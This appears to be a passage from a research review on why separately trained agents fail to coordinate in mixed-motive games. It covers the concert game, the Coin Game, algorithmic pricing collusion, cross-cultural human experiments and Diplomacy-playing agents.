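
### Forty training runs in the concert game

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues reported early results in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft of March 2021. They trained 40 pairs of agents with each method in the repeated concert game, then compared self-play with cross-play between runs. The average payoffs per round were:

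| Agents | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one utilitarian and one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

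LOLA agents lost about half their payoff when paired with agents from other training runs. In self-play, nearly all the pairs had ended up close to payoffs of (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2). Their policies depended only on the previous round, so the efficient patterns available were always Bach, taking turns and always Stravinsky. These happen to maximise the utilitarian function, the Nash product and the inequity-averse function, respectively. The same algorithm on the same game had produced agents that behaved as if they held different views of fairness, although no one had programmed these views in.

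The draft's explanation is that LOLA produces habits like tit-for-tat, which punish any departure from the pattern an agent learned. This is plausible, but the payoffs can't confirm it, because punishment and habit lead to the same behavior in this game. An agent that punishes its partner goes to a concert where the partner won't be, and so does an agent that simply sticks to its own habit.

The results for the tit-for-tat agents isolate the effect of disagreement more clearly. Agents with the same welfare function did almost as well when paired across training runs as when paired within the same run. After training, agents with different welfare functions never chose the same concert, and they scored zero regardless of which player had which function. In one of those pairings, each agent's welfare function leads it to the concert its partner prefers. The inequity-averse row agent goes to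 hear Stravinsky, where it would earn 2 if they met there, instead of 4 at Bach. The utilitarian column agent goes to hear Bach, where it would earn 1 instead of 2 at Stravinsky.

The agents did not retaliate. In their later paper, Stastny and colleagues explain that the tit-for-tat agents did not interpret the mismatch as defection in this game. The agents also had no other way to respond to it, so they kept going to separate concerts. Of the three degrees of harm, this is a missed gain, though the agents missed all of it.

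The near-perfect scores for agents with the same welfare function may slightly overstate how well such agents cooperate. In the later experiments, some utilitarian training runs in this game learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded those agents. A careful company could also discard them, since it would see the wrong payoffs in self-play. But a shared welfare function doesn't always determine what to do. Two agents that both favour even alternation can start with different concerts and never attend the same one. Besides agreeing on what is fair, they need a convention about which concert comes first.

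### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma was easier

The same methods did much better in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The draft subtracts 3 points from every payoff in the version at the start of this report, which doesn't change the players' incentives. Stastny and colleagues found that LOLA agents from different runs cooperated in every pairing. Mutual cooperation maximizes all the usual welfare functions in this game, so the utilitarian and inequity-averse tit-for-tat agents had nothing to disagree about.

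The original Coin Game gave a similar result. A red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The players do best together if each collects only its own colour, and separately trained agents usually did this.

The comparison is useful because the researchers used the same learning methods and cross-play test in both games. Separately trained agents still cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each could gain in the short term by cheating, but they failed to cooperate in the concert game, where neither could gain from a mismatch. The number of defensible ways to cooperate seems to have mattered more than the temptation to defect.

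This also explains why the problem was easy to miss. The draft notes that much of the research on cooperation between learning agents used games with a single obvious way to cooperate. When researchers studied negotiation between learning agents, as Cao and colleagues did in 2018, they did not test agents from separate training runs together. An algorithm could look reliably cooperative in either kind of test and still fail when separately trained agents had to agree on one of several ways to cooperate.

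### Fair-minded behaviour that looks like defection

An agent in the concert game has little opportunity to mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating. To study a richer case, Stastny and colleagues built an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, in which two coins appear on the grid at a time. A Cooperation coin gives a reward only if both players step onto it together. A Disagreement coin can be collected only by the player of the same colour.

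The players earn the highest total if they always take the Cooperation coin, but one then benefits more than the other. A utilitarian agent accepts this. Under a welfare function that also counts inequality, the player who benefits less should sometimes take a Disagreement coin, and its partner should not retaliate.

A tit-for-tat agent trained on the utilitarian function has not learned to make an exception for a partner that follows a different welfare function. When its partner leaves a Cooperation coin to collect a Disagreement coin, the partner gains something that the utilitarian policy would not have given it, just as a cheat would. Stastny and colleagues observed that agents classed some of these actions as defection and punished them, although the partner was following an impartial welfare function. The punishment policy minimised the partner's reward, so one agent was actively harming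 the other even though both had learned to cooperate.

The researchers could not measure success with any one welfare function, since the choice of function was the point in dispute. They scored each outcome by the function that favoured it most:

score = the highest value, over the welfare functions w, of (w(outcome) − w(failure)) / (w(best outcome) − w(failure)).

A pair gets 1 if its outcome is the best possible under either function, and 0 if it does no better than a complete failure to cooperate. Agents from different training runs scored as follows:

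| | Second player utilitarian | Second player inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **First player utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **First player inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Different welfare functions were disastrous in one mixed pairing and almost harmless in the other, most likely because the two players have unequal positions. When the player who benefits less is inequity-averse, it takes Disagreement coins that its utilitarian partner won't tolerate. When that player is utilitarian, it keeps going for the Cooperation coin and never claims the extra coins its partner would have allowed, so the two have no reason to fight.

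The danger is narrower than it appears from the zeros in the concert game. Two agents that were each too generous still missed each other in that game because they had to choose exactly the same concert. In the Coin Game, generous agents could get along without agreeing on a principle, and the serious failure came when each agent's idea of fairness favoured its own side. That may be the more common case in practice, since a company has a reason to be persuaded by the principle that suits it.

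Experiments with LOLA agents added little evidence of normative disagreement in this game. Most of the agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour. For the comparison, the researchers used the label "utilitarian" for agents that leaned slightly the other way, and they found few extra failures when they paired the two groups. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect any coins well. Independently trained agents therefore don't always disagree when a game has several fair outcomes. If a learning method reliably leads to one of those outcomes, agents trained with it will be compatible even if nobody has agreed on a principle.

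### How much can these small games prove?

The tit-for-tat results show how coordination can fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would. The researchers gave some agents one welfare function and others another, then paired them in a game where different functions require different actions. Since the agents could not revise their functions during play, a score of zero was almost inevitable. The LOLA result in the concert game is more informative about frequency because the agents developed different habits without anyone choosing them.

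According to the draft, the researchers used the utilitarian and inequity-averse welfare functions largely because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them, not because they are especially compelling. Real negotiating agents may not have an explicit welfare function. Their idea of a fair deal might come from examples, instructions and rewards that no designer summarised as a formula, which would make disagreements harder to predict and diagnose.

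In another simplification, every agent knew its partner's rewards and trained in an accurate copy of the game. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that real principals may use different simulators and may misstate their preferences to get a better deal. An agent would then have to decide whether an unexpected move reflects a different idea of fairness, a false belief about the game or a bluff, which would probably make mistaken accusations more common than in the experiments. On the other hand, the agents in the experiments had very few ways to respond. They could not talk, and those trained on a single function could not switch to another, although the researchers also built agents that could switch.

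### Few later tests of the same problem

Researchers have rarely repeated this kind of experiment. Recent work on zero-shot coordination still focuses on common-interest games, including the experiments of Hayler and colleagues and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). Work that builds on LOLA uses mixed-motive games, but it often tests agents with the partners they trained with. For example, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea to language models and has each trained pair play 100 games together.

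Huh and Mohapatra (2025) report one exception in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*. They fine-tuned a language model, Gemma 3, to play several classic games, including Battle of the Sexes, an older name for Bach or Stravinsky. The players still reached the outcomes they had been trained to reach when paired with players from separate training runs or with partners that had received no special training.

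This is evidence that separate training does not necessarily break cooperation in bargaining problems. But the test was much easier than the one in the concert game. All the players came from the same base model, were trained towards the same objective and exchanged two rounds of messages before they acted. In earlier tests of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, messages alone had not been enough, so the researchers kept a set of extra instructions written by another model that had learned to adjust the rules of the game.

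Huh and Mohapatra also tested players with different objectives in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One aimed for an equilibrium, which in a single round means mutual defection, and the other aimed for a Pareto-optimal outcome. Neither intended to deceive, but their messages showed considerable distrust and play leaned towards mutual defection. When each player knew the other's objective, they reached the better outcome. The result hints that hidden differences in objectives can damage cooperation, but it isn't a clean example of two cooperative agents failing, because one was assigned to seek an equilibrium that is bad for both.

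*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a larger contest, in which language-model agents from 25 teams took part in simulated social situations. In one, friends with different favourite pubs had to choose where to meet, which closely resembles the concert game. In another, merchants haggled over the price of fruit. The agents faced scenarios and partners they had not seen before, and the best agents also played one another.

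The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Needing to coordinate, negotiate or follow a convention each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The contest did not compare each agent's score with strangers to its score with copies of itself, so it is hard to tell whether incompatible habits or poor play caused the low scores. Smith and colleagues also report that the language model, Gemma 2, sometimes failed to produce a meaningful response. Every team had to use this model, so the agents differed only in the code around it.

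An AI agent's unfamiliar partner can also be a person. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), two players divide a set of disks on a board without talking. Each player assigns every disk to itself or to the other, and if they disagree about a disk, both lose 20 per cent of its value. Any division without a contested disk is an equilibrium, so the number of equilibria doubles with each added disk. The researchers matched a language model, GPT-oss-120B, with recorded choices by human players, and it did about as well as a cooperative partner. This suggests that the model and people favour fairly similar divisions, at least when the positions of the disks can guide both players.

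Experiments with copies of one model also help to interpret failures between different models. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of a language model play single rounds without communicating, and told each copy that its partner was the same model. Several models scored above the equilibrium baseline in most two-player games, but the open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available, scored below it in Battle of the Sexes. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) similarly reports that language models that could not communicate chose the same option in only 47 per cent of its Battle of the Sexes scenarios, slightly less often than if each had tossed its own coin.

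Two copies of an agent can fail to coordinate in this game because they share a policy but have roles with different preferences. If both follow the rule "choose the option I prefer", the row player goes to hear Bach and the column player goes to hear Stravinsky. A mismatch between two companies' agents in such a game is therefore weak evidence that their training is incompatible, unless each agent does clearly better with copies of itself.

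## Can a mismatch lead to retaliation or mutual defection?

Agents in the concert game could do little about a mismatch except repeat it. In a game that allows defection, an agent that mistakes an unfamiliar form of cooperation for defection may defect in response.

Suppose two companies' agents send files over a shared data link every day. An agent can hold back its traffic, which is the cooperative choice, or send everything at once. The payoffs are those of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 points subtracted from each, so they now resemble the cost of delays:

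| | Hold back | Send everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Send everything** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The agents can hold back in two ways that relieve the link equally. Agent A compresses its files, while agent B leaves gaps between its files. Both follow tit-for-tat and start by holding back. But each has practised only with copies of itself, so A counts only compression as holding back, and B counts only gaps.

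In round one, both agents hold back and get −1, as each would with a copy of itself. A then finds that B's files are uncompressed, and B finds no gaps between A's files. Each takes this as a defection and sends everything at once in round two. From then on both agents really are defecting, so each gets −2 per round for as long as they keep meeting. If the companies check their logs later, each will find a partner that defected in almost every round, and little evidence that the defections began with a mistake.

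Mutual defection can still follow if only one agent becomes more tolerant. Suppose A learns to recognise both gaps and compression as cooperation, but still cooperates only by compressing. In round two, A cooperates again while B defects, so A gets −3 and B gets 0. A retaliates in round three, and B keeps defecting because it still hasn't seen anything it counts as cooperation. To prevent this, A would have to leave gaps itself.

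### Why forgiveness repairs an error but not a mismatch

Tit-for-tat can also lead to retaliation between agents that do recognise each other's cooperation. If one of them defects once by accident, its partner retaliates in the next round, while the first agent copies the partner's earlier cooperation. The two then take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. Each gets 0 and −3 in alternate rounds, an average of −1.5 per round.

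The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. If each agent has a one-in-three chance of cooperating after a defection it sees, full cooperation resumes after an accident as soon as one agent forgives the other. On average, the pair goes through three rounds in which only one agent defects, counting the accident itself, and loses a combined 3 points.

Under a standing mismatch, forgiveness does not lead anywhere, because neither agent recognises the cooperation that it gets in return. Each sees a defection in every round and holds back one time in three regardless of what the other does. Both hold back in 1/9 of rounds, both defect in 4/9, and only one holds back in the remaining 4/9. Each agent's average payoff is

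(1/9)(−1) + (2/9)(−3) + (2/9)(0) + (4/9)(−2) = −15/9 ≈ −1.67.

| | No forgiveness | Forgives one time in three |
|---|---|---|
| Matched agents, after one accident | −1.5 each | Return to −1 each after three rounds on average |
| Mismatched agents | −2 each | −1.67 each |

More generally, if both mismatched agents forgive a share q of the defections they see, each averages −2 + q. They would reach −1 only by forgiving every defection, which would leave them with no defence against real cheats. If q is above ½, a partner that always defects averages −2 + 2q, which is more than the −1 it would get by cooperating. An agent that needs to deter patient cheats can therefore forgive at most half of all defections, and at that limit each side still loses half a point per round to the mismatch.

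### When judging by payoffs helps

In the example, each agent's own payoff was better evidence of what its partner had done than the partner's file format. An agent that holds back gets −1 if its partner also holds back, and −3 if its partner sends everything. Both got −1 in round one, so an agent that judged its partner by this payoff would have correctly concluded that the partner had cooperated, and would have held back again. It would still detect a real defection in the round where it happened, so judging by payoff would not make it easier to exploit.

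Judging by payoffs works only if each agent benefits from the other's form of cooperation. Suppose that compressing files and leaving gaps interfere with each other, so that both agents get −2 in round one even though both held back. Each has received less than cooperation should bring, so two agents that judge by payoffs would start to retaliate, just as two that judge by acts would.

Payoffs must also show clearly what the partner did. If other companies' traffic can also delay the files, an agent may blame its partner for a delay the partner didn't cause. And the agents must agree on what payoff each should expect. The tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game judged by rewards, but some still punished partners that followed a different idea of fairness. Judging by payoffs can therefore resolve a mismatch over the form cooperation takes, but not a disagreement over how to divide the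 gains.

### Pricing algorithms that meet a new rival

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) found that cooperation broke down among agents that had learned to set prices. Economists had already shown that simple programs can learn to collude, keeping prices high without any agreement or instruction to do so. For the firms, this is cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other.

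In each round of the game, two firms each choose a price from a list of 20. The cheaper product sells more, but some customers still prefer the more expensive one, and others buy nothing if both prices are high. Each unit costs 1 to produce. Competing firms would charge about 1.47, the equilibrium price if the game is played only once. If the firms acted as a monopoly, they would charge about 1.92, and each would earn about 50% more.

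Each agent sees both firms' prices from the previous round and learns by Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge in every situation. There are 400 possible pairs of past prices and 20 possible new prices, which makes 8,000 entries. After each round, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (current profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation),

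where δ is the weight that it gives to future profit. The agent chooses many prices at random early in training, then relies more and more on its table. Training ends when neither agent has changed its preferred action for 100,000 rounds in a row. This took over two million rounds on average.

Eschenbaum and colleagues measured the result with a collusion index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

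The index is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the firms do as well as a monopoly. The researchers trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels, and the average index at each level was between 0.70 and 0.87. To check that the agents had learned more than a habit of charging high prices, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price to about the competitive level. The other agent cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the earlier price.

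The researchers next paired agents from separate training runs. The new rivals had the same costs as the original ones and had been trained with the same program, and neither agent could learn any further. Collusion disappeared, and the pairs earned competitive profits on average. Letting them play longer did not restore the high prices.

Each agent had learned to punish and forgive in ways that suited the partner it trained with. Even pairs that had settled on the same high price could react differently to the same price cut. For instance, one agent might raise its price slightly to signal an end to a price war, while a rival from another training run has learned to wait for a larger rise. These differences don't show while both agents keep prices high.

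The change of partner may not explain the full size of the breakdown, because the researchers also started the new pairs from random past prices. In one of the original pairs they examined, some starting prices led away from collusion even though the agents had trained together. Another original pair always returned to the high price. But when the researchers combined one agent from each of these two pairs, no starting point led to the price that both original pairs had reached. Mismatched policies clearly contributed to the fall, although the averages don't show how much of it they caused.

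Agents also did badly when they met a rival whose costs differed from those of the rival they had trained with. The index fell by 72 per cent on average, from about 0.80 to 0.22. The fall was smaller than between firms with equal costs, because the lower-cost firm often kept some of its extra profit.

Collusion largely recovered when the agents could keep learning from their new rivals, even without choosing prices at random. Once they settled again, firms with different costs had recovered between 65 and 88 per cent of the possible gain from collusion. But Eschenbaum and colleagues think relearning takes too long to be practical in real markets. If firms changed prices once an hour, even the original two million rounds of training would take more than 200 years.

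The researchers did find a way to make collusion survive a change of partner. They let each agent see only its own last price, which cut its table from 8,000 entries to 400. In the markets with higher costs, these agents still learned to charge high prices, and they earned almost the same profits with new rivals as with their training partners. Further learning in the new pairs lowered their profits. The researchers conclude that companies could make collusion robust by agreeing on the general design of their algorithms, even if each trained its own.

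This solution would be risky for a firm whose rival did not use it. An agent that can't see its rival's price and has stopped learning can't respond when the rival undercuts it. The restricted agents avoided mistaken retaliation partly because they couldn't retaliate at all.

### How often do punishments support high prices?

Q-learning is an old and slow method, so newer algorithms may behave differently. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained 100 pairs of agents in a very similar market with soft actor-critic. This method uses neural networks instead of a table and can choose any price within a range. Training lasted 50,000 rounds, or about six years at one price change an hour. On average, the agents ended up with about 30 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, much less than the Q-learning agents.

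Frick then made each agent in turn undercut its partner for one round and measured whether this was profitable. It was unprofitable in 36 per cent of cases. In these cases, the partner punished the price cut for one round, and then both agents gradually raised their prices again. In most of the other cases, the agent that cut its price gained very little, typically a few hundredths of a per cent. Still, in many of the simulations high prices persisted even though punishment was too weak to make undercutting unprofitable.

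The 36 per cent is not a rate of collusion, because undercutting failed to pay in 41 per cent of cases after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Firms that already charge competitive prices have little to gain from cutting them, so this kind of test can indicate collusion only when prices are high.

If learned punishments are less common than the Q-learning experiments suggested, mistaken retaliation may also be less common. However, Frick did not pair agents from different runs and leaves this to future work. One pair he examined closely suggests that an unfamiliar rival could still do lasting damage to collusion. The pair's collusion survived small price cuts, but a large one led both agents to settle near the competitive price and stay there. A new rival could have the same effect by starting with a much lower price than the agent was used to.

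### A breakdown that benefits customers

When two pricing agents stop colluding, both firms lose profit, which counts as a conflict between them under the definition used here. But their customers now pay about 1.47, compared with 1.92 under monopoly pricing. A competition authority would welcome the mismatch and would worry more about companies that designed their algorithms to cooperate.

On average, the Q-learning agents' profits fell back to the competitive level but not below it. In some markets, the agents could have hurt each other by selling at a loss, because a unit cost 1.70 to make and the lowest available price was about 1.36. Some pairs may have done this, since an average can hide them, but it was not the typical result. Each agent had learned to raise its own profit and had no separate goal of ruining its rival.

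### People from groups with different habits

Human groups also develop conventions that outsiders don't share. In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, Jackson and Xing (2014) had more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States, play a two-player online game. The game had three equilibria: two divided the reward very unequally, and the third divided it equally but offered a slightly smaller total. Players got nothing if their choices did not match, according to the news report *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014).

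Players in India chose the options that led to unequal payoffs significantly more often than players in the United States, who more often chose the equal one. Players also predicted the choices of people from their own country more accurately, coordinated with them more often, and earned more as a result. When the researchers prompted players to seek an unequal outcome, the Indian players responded more strongly than the Americans.

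Much like the agents in the asymmetric concert game, the players chose between a larger total and equal shares. The experiment shows that ordinary differences in background can make strangers miss a deal that both would have preferred to no deal. It is not evidence of retaliation, though, because a player who chose differently from a partner had only failed to guess the partner's choice.

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, looked more closely at whom people blame. They gave pairs of students the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, one student, the "manager", described eight of the pictures in a set order so that the other, the "employee", could pick them out. Both students earned the same amount, and they earned more the faster they finished. They swapped roles after each round.

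Over 20 rounds, each pair developed its own code. One pair first described a picture at length as three people looking at graphs on two computers, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the last.

The researchers then merged the pairs two at a time. Each new group had a manager, the manager's old partner and an employee from the other pair. The average time rose to 130 seconds in the next round. Both employees got slower, the old partner because they had to sit through longer explanations meant for the newcomer. The groups improved with practice, but they still averaged 61 seconds in the last five of their ten rounds, compared with 52 in the last five rounds before the merger.

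Five other groups had three members from the start and worked as fast as the original pairs, so the size of the merged groups does not explain the delay. Of the students, 77 per cent expected the merged group to be faster than it was, even though they could look at both pairs' earlier times and earn money for an accurate forecast.

In a few sessions, people became openly annoyed. One manager kept telling a new employee to look for coffee mugs, while the employee tried to check whether the picture had a cupboard in the back, because her old pair had named it by that feature. In another session, a new employee angrily told the manager to stop describing people's clothes and just say how many people there were.

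The students also rated how good their partners were at the task, on a scale of 1 to 9:

| Who gave the rating | Familiar partner | Unfamiliar partner | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employees, rating managers | 6.7 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Managers, rating employees | 6.4 | 5.5 | No |
| Familiar employees, rating the other two members | 7.3 | 6.2 | Yes |

Each group of students gave lower average ratings to the person from the other pair. Managers and familiar employees tended to judge the newcomer as less capable, even though both said the newcomer had the harder task. The comparison is imperfect because students may prefer someone they have worked with for 20 rounds, and because the last row compares people in different roles.

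The students had no way to retaliate. They could not fire each other or cut each other's pay, and slowing down would have cost them money. Weber and Camerer suggest that, if managers could fire employees and employees could quit, both would do so too quickly because they would not expect communication to improve with practice. They did not test this, but they cite an earlier experiment in which people's misplaced blame also affected decisions about money.

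Another experiment came closer to showing how a failed attempt to coordinate can end cooperation. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes a study in which 122 high- and low-caste men from ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, India, repeatedly played Stag Hunt. In this game, both players do best by choosing a joint project, but a player who chooses it alone does badly. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014), high-caste men were 29 percentage points less likely than low-caste men to try again after choosing the project alone. The researchers think high-caste men tended to see the loss as an insult.

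Meeting someone from another group can make people more or less cautious. In *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures* (Camera, Gilmore and colleagues, 2024), Chinese and American participants played Stag Hunt online. Americans chose the risky joint project more often with a Chinese partner, while Chinese men chose it less often with an American partner. Overall, the results did not support the idea that mixing cultures makes players less certain of what others will do.

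### How severe was the harm?

These cases reach different points on the scale of three degrees:

| Case | Response to the mismatch | Degree of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data-link agents | Both defect from round two onwards | Return to non-cooperation |
| Q-learning agents with new rivals | Prices fall to the competitive level on average | Return to non-cooperation |
| Indian and American players | They choose different divisions and get nothing | Missed gain |
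| Merged student groups | They work more slowly and blame the newcomer or new manager | Missed gain |
| Stag Hunt players in India | Some stop trying for the joint project | Return to non-cooperation |

The data-link agents show that a mismatch alone can end cooperation, even between agents that would have cooperated with copies of themselves. The pricing experiment shows something similar in agents that nobody had programmed to punish. But none of these cases clearly involves active damage, unlike the punishment policy in the asymmetric Coin Game.

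Self-play can hide how dangerous such a policy is. Suppose the data-link agents punish by blocking each other's files, which leaves both with −5 instead of −2. If each agent always recognises a copy's cooperation, the punishment never takes place in self-play, and the agents still score −1. Making the punishment harsher doesn't lower that score, and the designer may prefer a harsh one because it deters cheating. With a mismatched partner, the harsher punishment more than doubles the loss in every round after the first. Training with occasional random errors would reveal part of this loss, because the agents would sometimes have to punish their own copies and then recover.

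## Does the problem persist in games with many players?

When two agents fail to coordinate, both usually lose. In games with more players, their failure can benefit a third, and a group that shares a convention can use it against an outsider. Some of the clearest evidence comes from agents that researchers at Facebook, now Meta, built for the board game Diplomacy between 2020 and 2022. These agents are older than today's language-model agents, and each could play only that game.

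### Alliances without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each starts with three or four units, and a player wins by controlling 18 centres. On every turn, the players secretly write orders for all their units and then reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit, including one that belongs to a different player. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they can communicate only through their moves.

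*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) notes that cooperation is almost essential for victory, although only one player can win. Two players may both gain by attacking a third, but a supporting order works only if it exactly matches the order it supports. If one player supports an attack on Munich while the other attacks Berlin, the support is wasted.

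Many games end in a draw, in which case a player with C centres usually scores C² divided by the sum of the squares of all players' centre counts. For example, a player with 10 centres whose three surviving rivals have 8 each scores 100/292, or 34 per cent. The seven scores always add up to 100 per cent, so equally good players average 14.3 per cent.

Because the total is fixed, no outcome is better than another for every player, so a failed alliance is not a conflict among all seven players under the definition used here. It harms the two players who could have worked together and benefits their rivals by the same amount.

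### Superhuman with two players, but not with seven

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. On each turn, DORA considers a few dozen promising actions for each player and estimates the value of the positions they lead to. It then calculates an approximate equilibrium for that turn and plays its own part of it. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible actions, so the training program also looks for better ones by making small changes to actions that already seem good.

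The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Five leading players, including the top-ranked player on a popular Diplomacy website, played 26 games against it after practising as much as they wanted. DORA's average score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. They compared DORA with a second DORA, trained with a different random seed, and with two agents that learned from human games. DipNet imitates human players, while SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues built, starts from imitation and then searches for a better action on each turn.

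| Agent A | Agent B | A alone among six of B | B alone among six of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

If one agent is simply stronger, it should score above 14.3 per cent when it plays alone against six copies of the other, and the weaker agent should score below that when the roles are reversed. SearchBot and DipNet fit this pattern, so DipNet's low score probably reflects weak play. But a difference in strength cannot explain why both DORAs did badly when alone. They had learned by the same method, and Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the two runs had settled on different equilibria, though they compared only this one pair. The six matching copies gained what the lone agent lost, and averaged about 15 or 16 per cent each.

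DORA's result against SearchBot probably has more than one cause. Each agent scored below an equal share when it played alone against copies of the other, which suggests incompatible habits, but DORA also had room to play better. An agent that learned from scratch without DORA's search for new actions scored 3.5 per cent against six SearchBots, and 8.0 per cent after brief further training with that search. The scores also can't show how much DORA's result was lowered by positions it had rarely seen in self-play, a problem that explained many failures in Overcooked.

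### Why the two-player guarantee fails

In a two-player game of pure opposition, the minimum payoff that an equilibrium policy guarantees player 1 is

v = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of V₁(π₁, π₂).

Any equilibrium policy for player 2 prevents player 1 from getting more than v. If a game has several equilibria, a developer can therefore take player 1's policy from one and player 2's from another, and the result will still be v. Separate training runs may produce different policies, but this doesn't change the result as long as both runs reach an exact equilibrium.

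DORA only approximated an equilibrium. A program trained specifically to beat the two-player DORA won about 90 per cent of its games, so DORA's record against people did not show that it was safe against every opponent.

With three players, the guarantee fails even for exact equilibria. Suppose players A, B and C share 1 point, and each names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they get half a point each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each player gets a third of a point.

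In one training run, A and B learn to name each other, while in another, B and C do. Both patterns are equilibria. But if a developer puts A from the first run with B and C from the second, A names B as it did in training and gets nothing instead of half a point. Naming C would not help, because B and C still name each other. No policy can guarantee A more than 0, since its payoff depends on whether the player it names also names it.

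Whether the problem persists also depends on how much the players need to cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play has produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, even though the guarantee fails there too. Poker players have much less need to cooperate, so an agent can do well without learning how its opponents form alliances.

### How the starting point affects the result

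The researchers also trained a version of DORA that started from networks trained on human games. One copy of it playing against six SearchBots scored 36.3 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for the original DORA. But the new agent scored 3.2 per cent against six DORAs, and DORA scored 2.2 per cent against six copies of the new agent. Starting from human play led training to an equilibrium that suited human-like partners but not agents trained from scratch.

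The agents differed in more than their starting point, because the more successful version kept taking its candidate actions from the network that imitated people throughout training. A version that could update this network scored only 20.5 per cent among six SearchBots. Longer training also lowered the successful version's score with them, from 36.3 per cent after 50,000 updates to 28.4 per cent after 300,000. An agent that starts with human conventions can therefore gradually lose them through self-play.

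### Training that penalises unfamiliar play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tried to prevent this drift by penalising an agent for departing from predicted human play. If τ is the policy that imitates people and π is the policy under consideration, each player maximises

expected score − λ × Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

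The sum runs over all actions a. It is zero if π matches predicted human play, and it grows as π favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Q(a) is the expected score from an action, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

For example, suppose people choose one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, but the rarer one scores 0.1 higher. The agent chooses the rarer action about 23 per cent of the time if λ is 0.1, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time if λ is 0.01. A strong penalty therefore preserves human habits even when they lower the score, while a weak one preserves them only when the alternatives are nearly as good.

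Two agents called Diplodocus assume that other players differ in how closely they follow human habits. Each agent predicts what such players are likely to do but uses a small λ when choosing its own action, so it can prepare for conventional partners without always copying them.

They tested the agents in 200 games, each with one AI agent and six people. In all, 62 people took part. They knew that an AI was playing, but not which player it was. The researchers also mixed each agent with a pool of other AI agents. The average scores were:

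| Agent | With six people | In the pool of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High, stronger penalty | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low, weaker penalty | 26% | 29% |
| Agent trained to beat imitations of people | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

Each agent played 50 games with people, and the standard errors were 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament did not conclusively show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, or even better than the agent trained to beat imitations of people. Diplodocus had a much larger advantage over DORA. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

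Among six human players, DORA did about as well as an average human, much better than either DORA agent had done among six copies of the other. This may be because six people have different habits and so can't combine against an outsider as effectively as six copies can. If so, tests with identical copies overstate the danger a lone agent would face in a varied population.

### Can human data serve as a common reference point?

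If two companies both train their agents to stay close to human play, the agents may be compatible even though the companies never agreed on any conventions. Gray and colleagues tested part of this idea with SearchBot, which calculates an equilibrium on every turn. Two copies might find different equilibria, so they averaged the policies from separate calculations. The result was about as close to an equilibrium as each policy was alone, and the policies were therefore compatible.

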